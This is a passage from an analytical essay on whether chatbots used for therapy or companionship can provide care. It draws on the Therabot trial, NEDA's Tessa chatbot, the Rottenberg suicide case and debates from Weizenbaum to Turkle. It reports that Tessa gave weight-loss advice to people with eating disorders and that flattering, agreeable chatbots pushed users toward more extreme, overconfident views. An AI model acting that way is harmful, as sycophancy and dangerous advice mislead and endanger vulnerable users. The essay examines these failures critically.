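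In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) make the related argument that products sold as companions turn intimacy into a commodity and rule out a genuinely reciprocal relationship, however attached the user becomes. The user may feel that someone else is in the relationship, but the only other party that gains anything is the business selling the product.

### What evidence would decide between them

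Zeavin's basic condition for auto-intimacy, that no other person replies, still holds for most language-model chatbots. Her description of a "closed circuit" does not, because ideas and habits of response enter from outside. Someone can still use a chatbot mainly to examine themselves, just as they can use a book that someone else wrote. Researchers could measure how far people do this.

Researchers could ask people to describe a personal problem, assign them at random to a blank journal, a fixed list of questions or a chatbot, and ask them to describe the problem again a week later. The results would support comparing a chatbot to a journal if the chatbot group's new explanations came mostly from their own earlier remarks, but not if many people had adopted explanations that first appeared in the chatbot's replies.

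To test whether the feeling of talking to someone else matters, researchers could give everyone identical replies, presented to one group as journal prompts and to another as messages from a named companion. If people disclosed more and felt better only with the companion, that feeling would explain part of the effect. The Sussex feedback doesn't allow this comparison because all of the users had the same friendly penguin.

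The company's influence on the conversation is easiest to isolate by changing the model's tendency to agree while keeping everything else the same. Vecchione and colleagues cite some evidence of this kind, from experiments in which flattering, agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and left them overconfident, with effects that lasted at least a week. That result is hard to explain if users are only relating to themselves.

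Researchers could separate the effects of training from those of data storage by studying people who run a downloaded model on their own computers. No company needs to receive their conversations, and none can alter the model overnight, but the model's training still shapes its replies. Song and colleagues recruited partly from an online forum for people who run models this way, but did not set out to compare these people with users of commercial services.

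## Whether there can be care without another person

No other person is present when a user types to a language model, however much the model adds to the conversation. Zeavin's remarks about wellness apps and automated hotlines suggest an argument about why that matters. The version below is a reconstruction from points she makes in separate interviews.

1. A medium can support a helpful relationship with oneself.
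2. The help can be real, and not just a feeling of having been helped.
3. Real help is not automatically therapy or care.
4. When no other person takes part, nobody can notice that the user is in danger or answer for what happens to them.

If all of this is true, people can get better through auto-intimacy without anyone having cared for them. "Care" here means taking responsibility for how another person is doing, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. The distinction between help and therapy comes from Zeavin's 2021 interview with Friedman, where she applied it to wellness products. Her 2023 conversation with Bender and Hanna is relevant to danger and responsibility because much of it was about organisations that automated their crisis services.

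### What the Therabot trial found

The best evidence that a language-model chatbot can help comes from Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College trained on therapy dialogues based on CBT. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to receive access to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

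Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported average reductions of 51% in depressive symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about weight and body image. Users spent an average of about six hours with the program and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients rate their bond with a human therapist.

These percentages overstate Therabot's effect, because people on the waiting list improved too. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that after eight weeks, Therabot users had improved by 7.93 points on a standard depression questionnaire and the waiting group by 4.22. The difference of 3.71 points, slightly less than half of the users' improvement, was statistically significant, as were the differences for anxiety and weight concerns. But participants knew which group they were in, and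 about 27% were receiving other treatment.

Comparison with a waiting list also can't show whether the conversation mattered. A daily reminder to write in a journal might have helped as much, and Heinz and colleagues call for trials that give the comparison group something to do. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* describes an early study of Woebot that came closer to this. Students who used Woebot for two weeks became less depressed than students who received only information, though their anxiety did not differ significantly. The same review covers 14 studies of CBT chatbots and finds consistent short-term reductions in depression, with mixed results for anxiety. These findings reasonably support the claim that the help can be real, at least for depression and over a few weeks.

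Therabot's users were not really alone, however, because staff checked all of its replies after it sent them. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Users sent roughly 26,000 messages, so these interventions were rare, but a single missed message could have been serious. Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the trial, told Dartmouth that no system of this kind was ready to work in mental health without supervision.

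The trial therefore tested a chatbot that clinicians monitored. It shows that people can benefit from conversations with a program, but not that they would be safe if nobody read those conversations.

### Why help is not yet therapy

Some companies themselves distinguish help from therapy. For *Does AI know you better than you know yourself?*, Kleeman (2023) interviewed Ross O'Brien, the UK managing director of the app Wysa. Whenever he called its users "patients", he hastily corrected himself, explaining that the company had no licence to treat people. The philosopher Serife Tekin told Kleeman that such wording is also convenient for start-ups, because those that serve "users" escape the scrutiny that clinicians face. Zeavin had made a similar complaint to Friedman about platforms that turn patients into users or consumers.

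US regulation is unsettled. KFF Health News quotes a complaint that the Food and Drug Administration gives no rigorous advice on what the standards should be. A government spokesperson replied that AI-based products the agency regulates must show reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness before they go on sale.

A regulator could make Wysa a treatment by licensing it, without any change to its software, so one could object that all this is only a matter of labels. A licence would make the company answerable for the results, which is part of what Zeavin finds missing, but it wouldn't put anyone there to notice that a particular user was getting worse. An article summarised by The Hastings Center calls the remaining problem an "ethical gap": therapy chatbots simulate a therapeutic relationship but cannot meet the ethical requirements that come with one.

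### Tessa and the eating disorders helpline

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit, decided to close its helpline and direct people to a chatbot called Tessa. The helpline had six paid staff, a couple of supervisors and up to 200 volunteers. Calls had increased during the pandemic, and the overworked staff had voted to form a union. Bender and Hanna regarded the closure as retaliation, which NEDA denied. A NEDA vice-president cited legal liability as a reason, saying of the volunteers' work that "we really can't accept that kind of responsibility".

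Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had lived with anorexia for 18 years and was in recovery, tried Tessa that May. It gave her weight-loss advice, which can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. After she posted about it, a psychologist who treats eating disorders got similar replies. NEDA at first disputed Maxwell's account, then conceded that Tessa might have given harmful information and took the chatbot down. According to Kleeman, psychologists originally wrote Tessa's replies in advance, and Cass, the company that ran Tessa, later introduced elements of generative AI.

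Maxwell, the user who caught the problem, was unusually well placed to do so because she was no longer ill. She told Kleeman that if she had still been ill, she would have clung to any advice that let her stay in denial. People who were still ill, whom Tessa could hurt most, were therefore the least likely to complain.

Tessa's failure does not prove that every program needs a person watching each conversation. The scripted version had done better than a waiting list in small studies, and its designers had never meant it to listen to people as the helpline's volunteers did. Volunteers can give bad advice too, but one volunteer's mistake affects one caller, and supervisors may hear of it, whereas a change to the software can affect everyone who uses it.

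Zeavin told Bender and Hanna that volunteers and bots were two mid-century ideas for helping large numbers of people cheaply, but she objected to treating them as interchangeable. Before she could answer calls on a rape crisis hotline, she trained in person for four months, including in how to respond to suicidal callers. She also noted that designers nearly always make therapy bots female, which fits her wider interest in how society treats caring as women's work.

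Her other criticism was that people who automate mental health care apply the ethics of data and forget the ethics of treatment. The support service Koko had offered its volunteers replies written by a language model, which they could edit or send. Koko said in its defence that people knew about this, but according to Bender, it meant the volunteers, not the people asking for help. Consent from the person operating the software might satisfy a rule about data, but a therapist would need the patient's consent.

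### Sophie Rottenberg and the question of who notices

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she had confided for months in a ChatGPT therapist called Harry. She also had a human therapist, who did not know she was suicidal. Neither did her parents or her best friend, who found the conversations on her laptop months after her death.

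ChatGPT had suggested she contact 988, the American crisis line, and nobody knows whether she did. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that people who intend to take their own lives need to connect with a human trained to assess the risk and get them into care. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to recognise warning signs, encourage people to contact someone they trust and direct them to crisis services.

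Laura Reiley believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to others. She may be right, but one case can't settle it, because people hid suicidal thoughts from their therapists long before chatbots existed. Her daughter also had human care, but what she told the chatbot did not reach the people providing it, so her death doesn't fit a simple contrast between people who have human care and people who have only a machine.

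Software can pick up signs of danger, as ChatGPT's suggestion of a crisis line shows, so the claim that nobody can notice danger needs some correction. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. NPR calculates that this would be more than 1.35 million people, if the company's count of its users is accurate. Rottenberg's case lacked a person who received the warning and had a responsibility to act on it, which the Therabot trial did have.

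Connecting every chatbot to the emergency services would not be a simple remedy, because hotlines' links to the police have caused harm. Zeavin told Bender and Hanna that officers sometimes go to a caller's home only because a call has dropped. The police could also trace calls in the early days of hotlines, but the hotlines refused to allow it. Someone who fears a police visit may prefer a chatbot because it can't send anyone.

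### Talkspace and the overworked therapist

Talkspace, the therapy platform that Zeavin tried, connects users with a licensed therapist, yet she criticises it more sharply than many services that don't. Danielle Carr, who reviewed *The Distance Cure* for The Nation, adds that a privacy failure at Talkspace revealed dozens of patients' names. Carr's main concern is the business model, which gives therapists as many patients as possible for the lowest possible fee. She cites a 2022 investigation of a similar company, Cerebral, where therapists burned out and quit, and patients repeatedly had to start again with new ones.

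Zeavin told Friedman that she cares about both patients and therapists' working conditions. She thinks platforms rarely keep their promises of care on demand or of a therapist who understands the patient's culture, which particularly harms people who have only just brought themselves to ask for help. She calls the process the "Uberization" of the profession. TAP Magazine's *Algorithmic Defenses Against Thinking* uses the same comparison, and describes a sector that first put financial goals before clinical ones, then standardised its treatments, and is now bringing in platforms and AI.

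Volunteers don't guarantee good care either. Crisis Text Line, where trained volunteers answer messages from people in distress, passed anonymised data from those conversations to Loris AI, a customer-service software company with the same chief executive.

A Talkspace therapist can notice danger and can lose their licence, so the service meets a condition for care that ChatGPT does not. But noticing danger takes time and continued contact with the patient, and a therapist with too many patients has little of either. Care may require another person, but having one is plainly not enough.

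### Weizenbaum against Colby

Joseph Weizenbaum and Kenneth Colby, who had briefly collaborated, argued over machine therapy in the 1960s and 1970s. Weizenbaum thought that only humans should listen to other humans' troubles, and called the idea of replacing a therapist with a computer "perverse". Colby answered that nobody in the state hospitals was available to listen, and asked whether patients should be left in anguish for the sake of a principle.

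The writer Pamela McCorduck, who knew both men, sided with Colby. In a memoir excerpted by the Computer History Museum, she suggests that Weizenbaum turned to moral arguments after his accusations of copying got nowhere. McCorduck is not neutral, since she says Weizenbaum became her determined enemy, and his motives don't affect whether his arguments were right.

Weizenbaum objected in principle to putting a machine in the therapist's role, so good trial results would not answer him. His objection doesn't rule out auto-intimacy, because a diary or a worksheet isn't presented as a therapist. The weakness of his position is that it offers nothing to the patient Colby had in mind.

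Colby's argument assumes that the program is better than nothing and that patients would otherwise have nothing. The Therabot trial supports the first assumption for a supervised chatbot. Nicholas Jacobson, its senior author, supports the second by estimating that the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Both assumptions were doubtful in the case of Tessa. Its weight-loss advice was arguably worse than no advice, and the alternative was a working helpline that NEDA had chosen to close. Cass's website nevertheless suggested that "any help is a good thing".

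Care is scarce partly because of decisions about what to pay for. The anthropologist Valerie Black, who studied a Silicon Valley company that makes therapy chatbots, describes how the belief that there can never be enough care makes artificial caregivers seem possible and even necessary. Tekin fears a two-tier system in which poorer people get the bots. Zeavin's history suggests another option, since the free hotlines trained volunteers to reach people who had no therapist. None of this helps a person who needs someone to talk to tonight, so Colby's argument remains strong in that case.

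### Companionship without demands

Sherry Turkle, a scholar of technology at MIT, opposes machine companions for a different reason. She argues that they offer companionship without the demands of friendship, and that people who get used to this come to expect less of each other. In Carr's summary of her books, talking to and through machines has damaged something essential in human relations. Carr thinks Zeavin wrote *The Distance Cure* partly against this view, though without naming Turkle.

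Arena's *Loving Machines* raises a similar worry about therapy bots. It cites a small study by the British academic Ian Tucker of people in a peer-support group who used chatbots. They liked that a chatbot was always available and expected nothing in return. The essay presents this as troubling in a group whose members are supposed to support one another. It argues that social situations become easier with practice, so people who practise on an undemanding machine may find other people harder to deal with.

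A defender of Zeavin could reply that therapy isn't reciprocal either, since patients don't have to ask how their therapist is feeling. If one-sided attention damaged people's ability to form relationships, therapy would already have done so.

But therapists do make demands, because they go on holiday, end the session on time and sometimes disagree. Tekin told Kleeman that she distrusts a "4am friend" because part of growing up is realising that other people will not always be available. This form of Turkle's objection is more convincing because it concerns what the patient learns from the other person's limits. Whether chatbots weaken friendships is still an empirical question. Tucker's study shows what people liked about chatbots but does not show what happened to their friendships afterwards.

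### Carr's demand for a standard

Carr accepts that physical presence is the wrong test of good therapy, but complains that Zeavin's broad categories make it hard to find a better one. Grouping a diary with SHRINK as auto-intimacy may hide the differences that matter most to a patient. Carr wants to know who provides a service, for whom, why and in what context.

Throughout the book, she also points to a trade-off in setting rules about who may offer care. Looser rules make care easier to find, sometimes from people in the patient's own community, but they also let in frauds. Tightening them keeps out some of the frauds but makes care scarce.

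In Zeavin's defence, a term can be useful without separating good examples from bad ones. The word "letter" is useful even though it covers both love letters and blackmail. Carr also reports that the book's coda criticises paying more attention to the setting of therapy than to its outcomes, which suggests that therapy should be judged by its outcomes. But Carr is right that nobody can use the term to decide whether to trust a particular app.

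Average outcomes alone are not enough to judge a service either. Therabot's figures would have looked almost the same if the staff had missed one participant's emergency. A usable standard would have to cover both how much a service helps most people and what happens to the few who are in danger.

The answer also depends on the user's condition. Someone filling in a worksheet about a quarrel at work can usually tell if it is making things worse, and can stop. They are looking after themselves, and it would be odd to require a clinician's supervision. A person in a crisis may be unable to judge their own condition, and then it is dangerous for no one else to be involved.

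In VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), Heinz imagines a patient who leaves a therapy session with an exercise and does it with a chatbot as a guide. The patient would work alone for most of the week but still have a therapist to go back to. But Rottenberg had a therapist too, so this would protect patients only if the therapist learned what they had told the program. Patients might tell the program less if they knew their therapist would read everything.
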